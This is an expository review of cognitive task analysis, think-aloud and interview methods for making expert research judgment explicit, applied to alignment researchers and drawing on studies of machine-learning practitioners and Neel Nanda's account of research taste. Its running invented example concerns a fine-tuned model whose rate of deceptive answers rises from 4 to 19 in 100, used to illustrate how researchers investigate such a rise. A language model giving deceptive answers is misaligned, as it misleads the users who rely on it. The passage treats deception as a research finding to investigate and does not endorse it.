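# Cognitive task analysis and think-aloud methods for making expert research judgment explicit

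## Research judgment and the methods for making it explicit

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide while they do a task. Psychologists and engineers developed these methods to study work whose most important parts an onlooker cannot see, such as commanding a fire crew, repairing electronics or interpreting aerial photographs. Scientific research is similar. A published paper describes how its authors ran an experiment but seldom explains why they chose it over others. Research judgment consists of the decisions a researcher makes without a written rule, such as which experiment to run next or whether to trust a result. Elicitation means getting a person to put this kind of knowledge into words or another recorded form.

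### What an alignment researcher has to decide

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Much of the work concerns language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They use this ability to answer questions and carry out tasks. A researcher may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behaviour. To see what changed, the researcher runs an evaluation, which is a set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, looking for signs of what led to that answer.

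Take an invented case. A researcher fine-tunes a model and runs the same evaluation before and after. Before fine-tuning, the model gave deceptive answers in 4 of 100 test conversations; afterwards it gives them in 19 of 100. Luck in the draw of conversations is a poor explanation. If the conversations are independent, a gap that wide would turn up roughly once in a thousand repetitions with no real change behind it. Any statistics textbook has the formula for that. No textbook has the answer to the decisions that come next:

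- whether to read the 19 conversations first or rerun the evaluation first;
- whether the rise is an artifact, meaning a result produced by the test, the measurement or the prompt and not by the property under study (whoever scores the answers may, for instance, mistake a new, vaguer style for deception);
- whether "deceptive" is the right word, or the model has merely become worse at facts;
- which comparison to make, for example fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on harmless text of the same length;
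- whether to use interpretability tools now or only after simpler explanations have failed;
- whether to drop the project that the fine-tuning was for and pursue the rise itself;
- when the evidence is good enough to tell colleagues.

Each of these is a decision point, a moment in a task when a competent person could have done something else. These decisions depend heavily on cues, the things an expert notices that change their reading of a situation. An experienced researcher might see that most of the 19 conversations open with the same line and immediately suspect the prompt. When a junior colleague asks how they noticed, the researcher may answer only that "it looked off".

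### Why experts leave so much unsaid

An answer like that can come from any of three quite different conditions, and how much an interviewer can hope to learn depends on which one applies.

Unwritten knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but has not written down. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain such a rule, but she could describe it to an interviewer. Interviewers should be able to get almost all of this kind of knowledge if they think of the right question. The alignment researcher may know that the scoring rule treats every refusal as evasive, but have had no occasion to mention it.

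Automated knowledge is knowledge used so often that its holder no longer notices using it. The education researchers Clark and Estes, quoted in LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis*, held in 1996 that "the vast majority" of what experts know is automated. They used this to explain why apprenticeship is slow and uneven, because the master does not know which actions to point out and some critical steps come up too rarely for an apprentice to see them. Asking experts about automated knowledge should therefore recover only part of it, though their account may sound complete. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) puts the possible loss at up to 70 percent of the necessary components and decision steps. Experts tend to answer a general question ("how do you check a result?") with a tidied account. An analyst can learn more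 by observing the expert at work or by going through one past case slowly with them.

A skill is uncodifiable if writing down everything its holder could say would not be enough to pass it on. Elicitation can still collect related information, such as the situations that call for the skill and examples of good and bad performance, but a learner has to acquire the skill itself through practice. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis in Aviation*, Seamster, Redding and Kaempf (1997) drew a related conclusion for aircrews, that automated skills need different methods of analysis from strategies, as well as different training, with many exposures to consistent stimuli.

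Scholars disagree about how much of research judgment belongs under each heading. The pessimistic view comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His slogan was "we can know more than we can tell", which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* traces to a 1967 book. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) applied the idea to science and attributed its progress to "indefinable powers of thought". On this view, no set of rules explains how a scientist finds a problem worth pursuing or establishes with certainty whether a proposed answer is right.

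Polanyi bases his argument on perception. People can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Polanyi argues that they attend to the face and are aware of its features only as clues to it. If they focus on the clues themselves, the clues lose their meaning, much as a pianist who concentrates on their fingers can freeze mid-piece. Polanyi cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who gave people electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned. Polanyi sees scientific discovery as the same process, but one that takes longer and requires rarer gifts.

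If that is right, no interview can make explicit a researcher's sense that a result "looked off", and asking about it during the work might even spoil it. But the examples do not fully support this conclusion. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects could not name the syllables, but the experimenters could, because they had chosen them. An analyst who compares cases may still be able to identify a cue that its user cannot report. Polanyi also held that the knowledge students gain by learning to identify diseases or rocks in practical classes cannot be put into words or pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar tested a skill of this kind in 1987. They analysed how experts tell the sex of day-old chicks and, according to LearnLab, brought novices close to expert performance with brief instruction. A chick is easier to judge than a research programme, though, and this objection applies much less to Polanyi's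 claim about finding a good idea than to his claim about recognising specimens.

Polanyi's cycling example holds whether or not one accepts his other arguments. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. This rule may be correct, but nobody learns to ride from it. Even successful elicitation can therefore leave a learner with a true rule they cannot use.

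The reply to Polanyi is that much of what people call tacit has simply never been put into words. This reply draws heavily on the work of the sociologist Harry Collins, although his best-known evidence at first seems to favour Polanyi. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new design of gas laser that already worked in the United States. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that all those who succeeded had got something crucial from personal contact. Decades later, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins concluded that a lot of what the laser builders had lacked was "tacit for no deep reason". Sometimes people keep secrets, and sometimes the person who knows does not realise what the other needs to hear. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge and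 thinks it is easy to make explicit, at least a bit at a time.

Collins does not think all knowledge can be made explicit this way. Bodily skills such as cycling can be explained in principle, but a third kind, which Collins calls collective, rests on a community's shared judgments, and nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee". For example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how much variation in the finished product is acceptable. The last decision in the invented case, when the evidence is good enough to tell colleagues, looks rather like the baker's, because the standard belongs to a research community and changes with it. Collins adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them. An expert's judgment may therefore feel mysterious whether or not the expert could explain it, and the only way to find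 out is to ask thoroughly and see what remains unexplained.

The laser story also shows a different kind of limit, because early builders copied a short electrical lead at the top of the device without knowing that its inductance mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this was not tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have had it; builders got the right length just by copying. The objection seems sound. Similarly, an alignment researcher who inherited a test prompt from a colleague may get reliable results because of a phrase that neither of them has ever thought about. Interviewing them both would not reveal that the phrase matters, but comparing their prompts with someone else's might.

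### From expert systems to fire commanders

CTA grew out of several practical efforts to capture expertise. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, dates the phrase to the late 1970s. Machines were taking over repetitive physical work, and older forms of task analysis, which recorded visible behaviour, missed most of the work left to people. Programmers building expert systems, which apply rules obtained from human specialists, met the same difficulty and found that obtaining the rules was the slow part. The armed forces wanted better training, and in 1985 Robert Glaser, Alan Lesgold and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh gave the US Air Force a report on cognitive task analysis for technical skills. Air Force researchers later developed PARI, a staged problem-solving interview that records the precursor (reason), action,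 result and interpretation of each step.

A separate line of research began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders about fires they had fought. This work led to the critical decision method (CDM), an interview that goes over one real, difficult incident several times using prepared questions, called probes, that each address one element of a decision, such as its cues, goal or alternatives. Militello, who joined Klein's company in 1991, recalls projects on fighter pilots' tactics, the removal of laundry stains and how nurses recognise a dangerous bowel disease in premature babies.

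CDM interviews take practice to conduct, and the US Navy wanted something its own instructors could use. In 1998, Militello and Robert Hutton introduced a simplified set of three methods. In the task diagram, an expert breaks the job into three to six steps and identifies those that need hard thinking. The knowledge audit collects short examples of particular aspects of expertise, such as spotting an anomaly or improvising. In the simulation interview, the analyst gives the expert a scenario to work through, then asks about each judgment. Militello tested the set on psychology graduate students new to CTA. After a six-hour workshop, twelve interviewed firefighters and eleven interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians. Raters found the material they collected accurate and specific to the job. This is encouraging for an alignment team without a psychologist, but the raters judged only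 what the students had collected, so the test doesn't show how much they missed.

Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, propose five questions that can be used to decide whether research suits such methods: whether the work is complex and uncertain, whether thinking is the real object of study, whether the analyst can reach relevant experts, what the analyst assumes about knowledge, and whether the findings could change practice. The question about experts is awkward for alignment. Hoffman describes an expert partly as someone whose judgments are "uncommonly accurate and reliable". A fire commander learns within hours whether a decision worked, while a choice of research direction may not prove right or wrong for years. Hoffman advises identifying experts by more than one method, using career interviews, measures of performance and colleagues' ratings, of which measures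 of performance will be the weakest for alignment researchers.

Analysts have at least used CTA in laboratories. *A cognitive task analysis of a visual analytic workflow* follows a biomedical specialist who explores networks of interacting molecules. It focuses on the step from describing relationships between molecules to explaining what those relationships might do in a disease, because earlier field research had indicated that scientists often falter there. This step resembles the one from "19 of 100" to a reason for the 19.

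### Families, steps and the choice of a method

In a 1994 review, the psychologist Nancy Cooke sorted elicitation techniques into three families. The first is observation and interviews. The second is process tracing, which gathers data on a specific task as it happens or soon after. It includes the think-aloud protocol, which is the recorded and transcribed speech of a person voicing thoughts during a task, and cued recall, in which people explain their actions while watching a recording of themselves. The third is conceptual techniques, in which experts sort, rate or diagram the ideas of their field and the analyst infers how those ideas are related. Burge's *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* groups techniques by the type of interaction and again by the kind of knowledge obtained, such as procedures, goals or classifications. The grouping by knowledge is more useful to someone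 who has a question and needs a method.

Whatever the technique, a project usually goes through five steps. *A developmental trajectory supporting the evaluation and achievement of competencies*, a work on training nurse practitioners, lists them as collecting preliminary knowledge, identifying how to represent it, eliciting knowledge, analysing and verifying it, and formatting the results. Preliminary knowledge comes largely from documents. Hoffman, who studied people who interpret aerial photographs of terrain, saw no sense in using an expert's time to ask "What is limestone?" In the invented case, the analyst would read the evaluation code, the scoring instructions and the 19 conversations before talking to anyone.

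Representation means deciding what form the knowledge will take, such as a sequence of steps, a decision tree or a table of cues. In *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams*, a project on a spinal operation, the team divided each task into subtasks and noted what type of knowledge each required before choosing elicitation methods. The paper also cites advice to combine two or more methods, since different methods may reveal different aspects of knowledge. After elicitation, the analyst codes the records and asks experts to correct the results. Formatting then turns the corrected results into something a learner or designer can use.

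In practice, researchers follow the listed steps loosely. In the nurse-practitioner project, they counted the first three steps as already complete because a professional body had published a set of competencies. *Designing for implementation* (Montesanti, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital trauma care, also used five steps, but these included a knowledge audit and drawing concept maps.

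The choice of method is similarly loose. Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, identified over 100 CTA methods in the literature. They counted how often each appeared in 1,065 studies, coded a subsample representing 60 percent of the most frequently published ones, and found that researchers did not consistently apply the same methods to the same ends. They concluded that CTA is "more craft than technology" and that there is no robust basis for choosing one method over another. Swaby and colleagues' later review of 80 clinical studies supports this conclusion. It found that 37 of the studies used the CDM, an interview designed for difficult incidents, but only 16 of the 80 concerned challenging or rare events. At least 21 studies therefore used the CDM on routine work, unless the reviewers defined "routine" too broadly.

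Nobody can therefore choose a method for alignment research based on a record of trials that compare the methods directly. The matches below rest on weaker grounds, namely when each method collects its data and which kind of knowledge it could plausibly elicit.

| Method | Decisions it suits | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud protocol | Choices made within minutes, while the reasons are still in mind | Whether one of the 19 answers is deceptive or just wrong |
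| Recording with cued recall | Quick, habitual moves that a researcher would not think to mention | Which conversation or log to open first |
| Notebooks, diaries and logs | Choices spread over weeks, whose order people misremember | When suspicion moved from the scoring to the training data |
| Critical decision method | A past choice that was difficult and had consequences | Dropping the original project to pursue the rise |
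| PARI | The next test, and what each possible outcome would mean | Whether the rise is an artifact |
| Knowledge audit | Short examples from across a whole job, before a closer study | Earlier occasions when a result "looked off" |

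## What interviews and observation show about machine-learning practitioners

An analyst who wants to study alignment researchers should first read studies of similar work. Machine learning has a fair number of these, because people who design software tools for engineers often interview the engineers first. Like alignment researchers, these engineers repair faulty models, choose settings and judge whether an improvement is real. But most of them build products, so they have customers who complain when something goes wrong. Far more researchers have interviewed machine-learning practitioners than have watched them work.

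### What practitioners say they do

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running in products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. The interviews took place by video call in 2021 and 2022 and lasted 45 to 75 minutes each. The researchers kept transcripts but no audio or video. The engineers described preparing data, trying out changes, releasing them to a growing share of users and watching for trouble, with a lot of manual checking and discussion. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that work on a model already in use would be fairly easy to automate.

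One study focused on a single decision in that loop, the choice of hyperparameters. These are settings fixed before training starts, such as how much the model's parameters change at each update. Engineers can have a program choose them. Grid search tries every combination from a list, random search draws combinations at random, and Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose which combination to try next. Bayesian optimisation usually needs fewer trials, yet many people still use grid search or adjust the settings by hand.

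For *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) studied why practitioners use "inferior" methods such as manual tuning and grid search. They interviewed 20 people, 14 of them academics, for 31 minutes on average, then ran an online survey in which 71 people answered the main questions and 31 reached the end. The "inferior" choices often made sense. Some people tuned by hand because they could guess what a setting did, change it and see at once whether they were right. One had altered a standard model design, did not know what would go wrong, and wanted quick feedback. Two academics used grid search because they would have had to explain any less familiar method in their papers.

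Hasebrook and colleagues found six goals, one of which was better performance. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents said they also wanted to understand their model better. Goals did not predict methods very well. For example, one interviewee tuned by hand to understand what was working, while another used Bayesian optimisation to get an idea of where good values lay. Hasebrook and colleagues therefore added fourteen circumstances that influence the choice of method, including colleagues' habits and competition for computers. They could not say how someone who tunes by hand picks the next value, which is the part that most resembles research judgment.

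Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners for an hour each before building the model-testing tool described in *Zeno*. All 18 tried to raise an overall score such as accuracy, but they also looked at real cases, because a good average can hide a group of inputs on which the model fails. One had found that a text-analysis model did badly on some clients' material, such as healthcare notes, because its training data contained nothing similar. Eleven made up their own inputs to provoke failures. Eight wanted to test in more detail than they did. The other ten built a special test set when they suspected a failure, to find out how common it was. An alignment researcher takes much the same step when going from one odd answer to a claim about how often a model deceives.

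### How the work has changed

Most of the people in these studies trained their own models and wrote their own code, which is now a smaller part of machine-learning work. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly ones trained by other companies (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying some prompts and seeing how the answers felt. Only three could say at all clearly what they did during a vibe check.

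The most detailed account came from someone building a creative writing assistant, who ran similar prompts for different characters and checked whether each answer sounded like a real person when read aloud. The practitioner recorded marks in a large spreadsheet but still described the result as based on vibes. Another practitioner kept a list of "quality markers", built up by asking exactly what was wrong whenever an answer seemed bad. Both had partly made their own judgment explicit without an analyst's help.

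Van der Maden and colleagues also found that teams collected plenty of test results but could not act on them. When an answer was bad, they could not tell whether the problem was in the prompt, the model or the retrieval step, which finds documents for the model to read. This difficulty is older than language-model products. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, point out that in deep learning, unlike ordinary programming, an error often can't be definitely linked to a single source.

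The other big change is that AI now does much of the programming. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared developers using coding agents, which write files and run code themselves, with developers using assistants that only chat or complete lines. The agents saved effort and completed some tasks the developers might not have managed alone, but the developers did not always understand what the agents had done. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that as AI takes over more research tasks, people may spend more of their time checking how experiments are designed and run. This makes it more useful for an analyst to ask how researchers read a report on an experiment they did not run, and less useful to ask how they write training code.

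### What observers have seen

Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, watched eight students think aloud while using ChatGPT to debug a short machine-learning program. The program predicted whether a person had a high income, and the researchers had planted three faults in it. The model's complexity was not limited, so it could memorise its training examples; the data was split into training and test sets without shuffling; and the program did not adjust for one income group being much rarer than the other. The students did not know how many faults there were. Two students dealt with all three, four with two, and two with one. Some still left the program performing worse than when they started.

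Bo and colleagues then classified each exchange by whether the student or ChatGPT was leading. A student who asked which settings mattered most for this type of model was leading, whereas one who asked what was wrong with the code was being led. Four of the five best scorers led in at least half of their exchanges. Students who led still made mistakes, though. One asked for code to standardise the data, which this type of model does not need, and ChatGPT supplied it without pointing this out.

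The students' final scores correlated strongly (0.93) with their scores on a five-question quiz they had taken beforehand, but not with their ratings of their own experience. Because there were only eight students, the size of the correlation is uncertain (the 95 percent interval is about 0.65 to 0.99). The result is still a reason not to recruit experts by asking people how expert they are.

Those participants were novices working on a small practice problem. The best observations of experts come from *TasteVal*, for which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) hired 24 people with relevant research experience to set a human baseline for AI models. Some had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each person worked on one of eight research problems, on topics such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models, and making models withstand prompts designed to make them misbehave. That last topic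 is alignment research by most definitions.

The experts described an experiment in words, an AI agent programmed and ran it, and the experts read its report before deciding what to do next. Each had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a processor used for training models, and 120 hours overall. They could search the literature but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This arrangement removes programming from the experts' work and leaves a written record of each experiment they chose. The record may not include their reasons, however, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not report asking for them.

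The strongest AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the best expert on each task. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score (2.3 times the efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Experts' judgment may still be worth recording, because every task came with a clear score to improve, and research problems often don't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and no expert attempted this harder version, so nobody knows whether experts would have done better than the models. Alignment researchers usually face something like the harder version, since they have to decide for themselves what counts as deception.

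Most other observation comes from trials of new tools. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), seven people at a bank used an interpretability tool to explore a model, reasoning aloud and naming the questions they were trying to answer. In *Guided Hyperparameter Tuning Through Visualization and Inference*, Joo, Bao and colleagues (2021) watched four deep-learning users read plots of past experiments, with and without suggested settings. Such trials mainly show how people cope with an unfamiliar tool. In *DeepSeer* (2023), a trial of a program for debugging neural networks, 25 of the 28 graduate students had never used a debugging tool for deep learning.

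Fieldwork inside companies can reveal behavior that people would be unlikely to mention in an interview. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 industry practitioners about how they try to make models understandable. In *Trust in Data Science* (2020), fieldworkers saw data scientists do nearly the reverse. When business colleagues were uneasy, the data scientists stressed how good the results were and played down the need to understand the model. Both findings can be true, since someone may want to understand a model and still reassure a colleague who can't. But interviews about interpretability would probably have revealed only the effort to make models understandable, which is the more respectable behavior.

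There seems to be no published study in which experienced deep-learning researchers think aloud while doing their own unfinished work. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) suggests one would be feasible. Professional developers shared their screens while working on a current bug for half an hour or more, and treated the observer as a new colleague programming alongside them. One developer allowed only an audio recording, to protect intellectual property, and some companies kept ownership of the recordings. AI companies would presumably want similar or stricter terms. The observer also asked questions during the work. None of the developers thought this hurt their performance much, but it may still have changed how they worked.

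### Decisions that recur

Several decisions come up repeatedly in these studies, with very uneven evidence behind them.

Experienced practitioners tend to check the data before the model. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed preferred to change the data rather than invent new model designs. The bugs they recalled included dropped special characters and test-set information leaking into training. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), interviewees complained that the "toy datasets" used in tutorials leave engineers unprepared for the problems of real data.

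This evidence is nearly all self-report, and much of it is more about improving a model than finding out why it failed. People who build on another company's language model usually can't inspect its training data, but they can inspect the prompt and the retrieved documents. In the invented case of the 19 deceptive answers, the researcher could check the fine-tuning examples, the test prompts and the scoring rule. The underlying habit may be to suspect whatever went into a result before accepting what it seems to show, but no study has tested whether that habit carries over to cases like these.

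Checking new results against a baseline, a known result used for comparison, has better support. Sometimes the baseline is an older or simpler model. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Shankar and colleagues, reports that engineers often switched back to such a model when a new one had problems. Comparing versions can be difficult, though. Cabrera and colleagues found that teams ran their tests inconsistently and in different tools, so records of past performance were often scattered or lost, and a team could easily miss that a new version had become worse at something.

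A baseline can also be the same experiment run again. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between runs, and later dismissed any single-run improvement smaller than this spread. If identical runs differ by two points, a one-point gain from a single run is not yet evidence that a change helped. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading AI models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run.

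This is the clearest example of expert judgment observed in these studies, and it is easy to write down and teach. It also exposes a gap in the invented case, where the statistical test accounted only for chance in which conversations were sampled. The researcher fine-tuned the model just once, and a second run with another seed might give 8 deceptive answers, or 30.

Much less is known about stopping a run. The engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues were wary of "keeping GPUs warm", which means running experiments just to keep expensive processors busy, and said it was better to drop bad ideas early. The experts' behavior in TasteVal seems consistent with this. They usually changed one thing per experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled it except for a bug. A single-change experiment should be easier to abandon halfway,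 because a poor early result counts against only one idea.

No one has reported what experts see in a half-finished run that makes them stop it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that when they made another model, Claude Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it often made numerical predictions of the results and listed in advance the conditions for stopping a run. An analyst could ask a human researcher to do the same, then check whether the researcher follows the list.

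### Why general interviews produce topics

These interviews have yielded few cues, partly because of how the interviewers analysed their transcripts. In thematic analysis, researchers label passages with short names called codes, merge codes with similar meanings and group the rest into themes. Hasebrook and colleagues began with 241 codes and finished with 21. For example, they merged knowledge about Bayesian optimisation and knowledge about grid search into a single code for how well a person understands the available methods. Merging codes this way is sensible if the aim is to list what influences people, but it discards what each person knew about grid search and when that knowledge led them to avoid it.

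Shankar and colleagues' code list has five headings: tasks, business and organisation, operations, bugs and pain points, and systems and tools. "Copy-paste anomalies" is listed under bugs and pain points. A newcomer can learn from this entry that these anomalies occur, but not what one looks like or what first made an engineer suspicious.

The interview questions matter at least as much as how the answers are coded, since general questions tend to get tidied answers. Interviewers who plan to build a tool also have reason to ask about problems, so they hear complaints. Shankar and colleagues saw the main themes settle by the sixteenth interview, and Cabrera and colleagues stopped recruiting when the last few interviews produced no new themes. Stopping when new themes no longer appear is standard practice, but it favours whatever many people repeat. A cue that only one person in the sample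 has learned to notice will hardly ever become a theme, although it may be what makes that person better than the others.

In computer security, reverse engineers work out what a program does without its source code. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 of them for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, using a modified critical decision method. Each engineer was asked to choose a program they had recently analysed, open the same tools and repeat their steps on a shared screen. The interviews lasted 70 minutes on average. At each decision, the interviewer asked how the engineer had made it. When an engineer recognised a pattern, the interviewer asked why it had stood out and how they knew it was not some other pattern.

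The engineers' answers were specific enough to count. When scanning a part of the program, 15 of the 16 looked at its text strings, 15 at its calls to system functions, 13 at the structure of its branches and loops, and 11 at its constants. One engineer gave an example that a learner could use right away. While studying malicious software, the engineer noticed the addresses of three well-known websites, then code that tried to connect to each of them, then a check on the result. From experience, the engineer concluded that the program was only testing whether it had an internet connection.

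Coding does not by itself remove cues. Votipka and colleagues also coded their transcripts and grouped the codes, but they kept the cues because their interviewer had asked for them and their list of codes had a place for them. Their method has weaknesses, however. The engineers already knew how each analysis had ended, which may have led them to remember the work as more orderly than it was, and three of them demonstrated on practice programs because their real work was confidential. Reverse engineers can also often test a guess by running the program, so they can learn which cues to trust more easily than most researchers can.

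Interviews based on the critical decision method don't always elicit cues either. In *Making expert processes visible*, Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022) used the method with 11 theoretical physicists, going over a recently finished project several times with each. They set out to map the steps of the work but ended up describing two broad activities, making assumptions and using analogies. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) lists 29 decisions identified from interviews with 52 scientists, engineers and doctors. The researchers deliberately left out the reasons, on the grounds that people remember what they decided more accurately than why. They have a point, but without the reasons a learner can see where judgment is needed and not how to exercise it.

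In the invented case, an analyst who wanted both could ask which of the 19 conversations the researcher opened first, and what in it made the researcher doubt the scoring rule before doubting the model.

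## How alignment researchers have described their own judgment

Nobody appears to have published a cognitive task analysis of alignment researchers. Three web searches and two preprint searches, which paired alignment research with "cognitive task analysis", "critical decision method" and "think-aloud", had found no formal study as of December 2026. The searches did not cover PubMed or the news, and they could not have found a company's unpublished studies.

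An alignment team should be able to borrow either of two existing interview approaches. Verostek and colleagues typically interviewed each physicist for an hour to an hour and a half, far less time than watching a long project would have taken. For *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, the interviewers said very little while each person told their story, then asked for detail. Until an alignment team tries one of these approaches, the best evidence is what alignment researchers have written about their own work, along with some interviews done for other purposes.

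### Nanda's account of research taste

The fullest account is *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda draws on his experience of supervising more than 20 papers. He gave the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro a long voice memo and a large collection of his earlier posts, and credits the model as a co-author. This is a quick way to collect unwritten knowledge, but a memo contains only what its speaker thinks to mention, and a model may tidy it further when turning it into a post.

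Nanda divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, the researcher runs many quick experiments and plots the results in different ways to gain information, and does not yet need a hypothesis. Understanding begins once the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count against it. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that a chat model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and gathers enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. While doing this, the researcher often finds that an experiment is missing and goes back a stage or two.

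The scheme may be most useful for diagnosing why junior researchers often get stuck early in a project. Nanda thinks this happens because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They feel bad about not having a hypothesis. In the invented case, a novice might rush to test whether fine-tuning "made the model deceptive" before finding out what the 19 answers have in common. A novice who has read Nanda's diagnosis can recognise the mistake and go back to exploring.

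Alignment researchers usually call this sort of judgment "research taste". The forum page *Research Taste* defines it as an intuition for productive lines of inquiry, which makes it sound like a talent for picking problems. Nanda's definition is much wider and comes close to research judgment as a whole. It covers any open-ended project decision with no obvious right answer, including which anomalies to investigate, how to design an experiment that separates competing explanations, and what to leave out of a paper.

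Nanda splits taste into four parts. Intuition is the fast feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field, such as how language models work and what each interpretability technique can show. The strategic picture covers which problems matter and what other people have tried. Conviction is the confidence to continue after setbacks and, unlike the other three, isn't a form of knowledge. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Nanda warns that novices often develop conviction well before they can recognise a bad idea.

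An interviewer could probably elicit much of the conceptual framework and strategic picture just by asking, but intuition is the part most likely to have become automatic. Nanda says he gets excited by unexpected structure, flinches from messiness, and keeps thinking of other explanations after a bad experiment. These are reactions to cues, and he mostly leaves the cues out. A novice who feels nothing when looking at a plot that excited Nanda can't tell from this description what he saw in it. An interviewer using the critical decision method would ask him about one such plot and how it would have had to differ for him to find it boring.

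To design an experiment, Nanda imagines a world in which a hypothesis is true, works out what else would follow, and checks whether any of those consequences would make a good test. Someone else could follow this procedure, but they would need to know the field to think of the consequences.

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs many examples, whereas research supplies few. An experiment may give feedback within hours or days, but finding out whether a project was a good idea can take months, so he expects people to get better at choosing experiments long before they get better at choosing projects. A student can learn faster from a mentor by predicting the mentor's answer and reasons before asking which of two experiments to run, then looking into any difference. The student can also paraphrase the mentor's reasoning so that the mentor can correct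 misunderstandings. Readers can practice similarly by guessing a paper's methods and results before reading on, though published papers are a biased sample. For students' own projects, Nanda recommends written predictions, a research log and a review of at least an hour after each small project.

This is plausible advice, but predicting a mentor's answers teaches a student to agree with the mentor, who may be wrong. Nanda concedes that many mentors have poor taste, or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. Strategic judgments can also change. His own team has since moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. No trial seems to have compared students who follow his advice with students who don't. The advice rests on his experience as a supervisor and on his description of his own thinking, which may be inaccurate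 in places.

### Contrasting accounts

Nanda's advice suits work in which an experiment takes minutes. At that speed, he thinks, someone exploring should aim for a new plot every few minutes. Theoretical alignment research often has no experiment to run. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* says that two earlier descriptions of the theorist's method, one by Paul Christiano, give the general loop but "lack details". It outlines how a major mathematical problem is solved. Researchers reduce it to one key conjecture, somebody finds a new method that settles an important special case, and others extend the method until it solves the whole problem. A theorist who works this way may go a long time without a result, and presumably has fewer signs that it is time to stop.

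*Methodological Therapy* (2022) came from a three-person team at Conjecture, an alignment company, that studied how researchers produce knowledge. The team wanted established researchers to notice and question assumptions about method that they had stopped examining, such as the belief that one must prove a statement to learn whether it is true. Nanda presents an experienced researcher's intuitions mainly as something for novices to acquire, but Conjecture suspected that some old habits were holding the field back. If Conjecture was right, an accurate record of expert judgment would include mistakes that a teacher should leave out. The team admitted that it had not yet explained how better models of knowledge production would quickly improve alignment research.

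The *Research Taste* page lists Ethan Perez's tips for empirical work, Lawrence Chan's advice to "touch reality as soon as possible" and a research journal by Thomas Kwa. An analyst might start with the journal, because someone writing general advice has less reason to include decisions that later looked foolish.

### What interviewers have asked

Several projects have interviewed alignment researchers or people in neighbouring fields, but the interviewers were not studying research judgment. In one project, interviewers asked ten AI safety researchers how they spent their days and which parts of the job they liked most and least, to help newcomers decide whether they would like the work.

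The researchers mentioned decision points anyway. Perez described spending one to six months implementing a project, until either something worked or he decided to change direction. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, disliked having to choose which of several ways of collecting data to try first. An interviewer using the critical decision method would have followed up either remark by asking for the most recent example. In the published summaries, each remark is followed instead by a description of the next part of the job.

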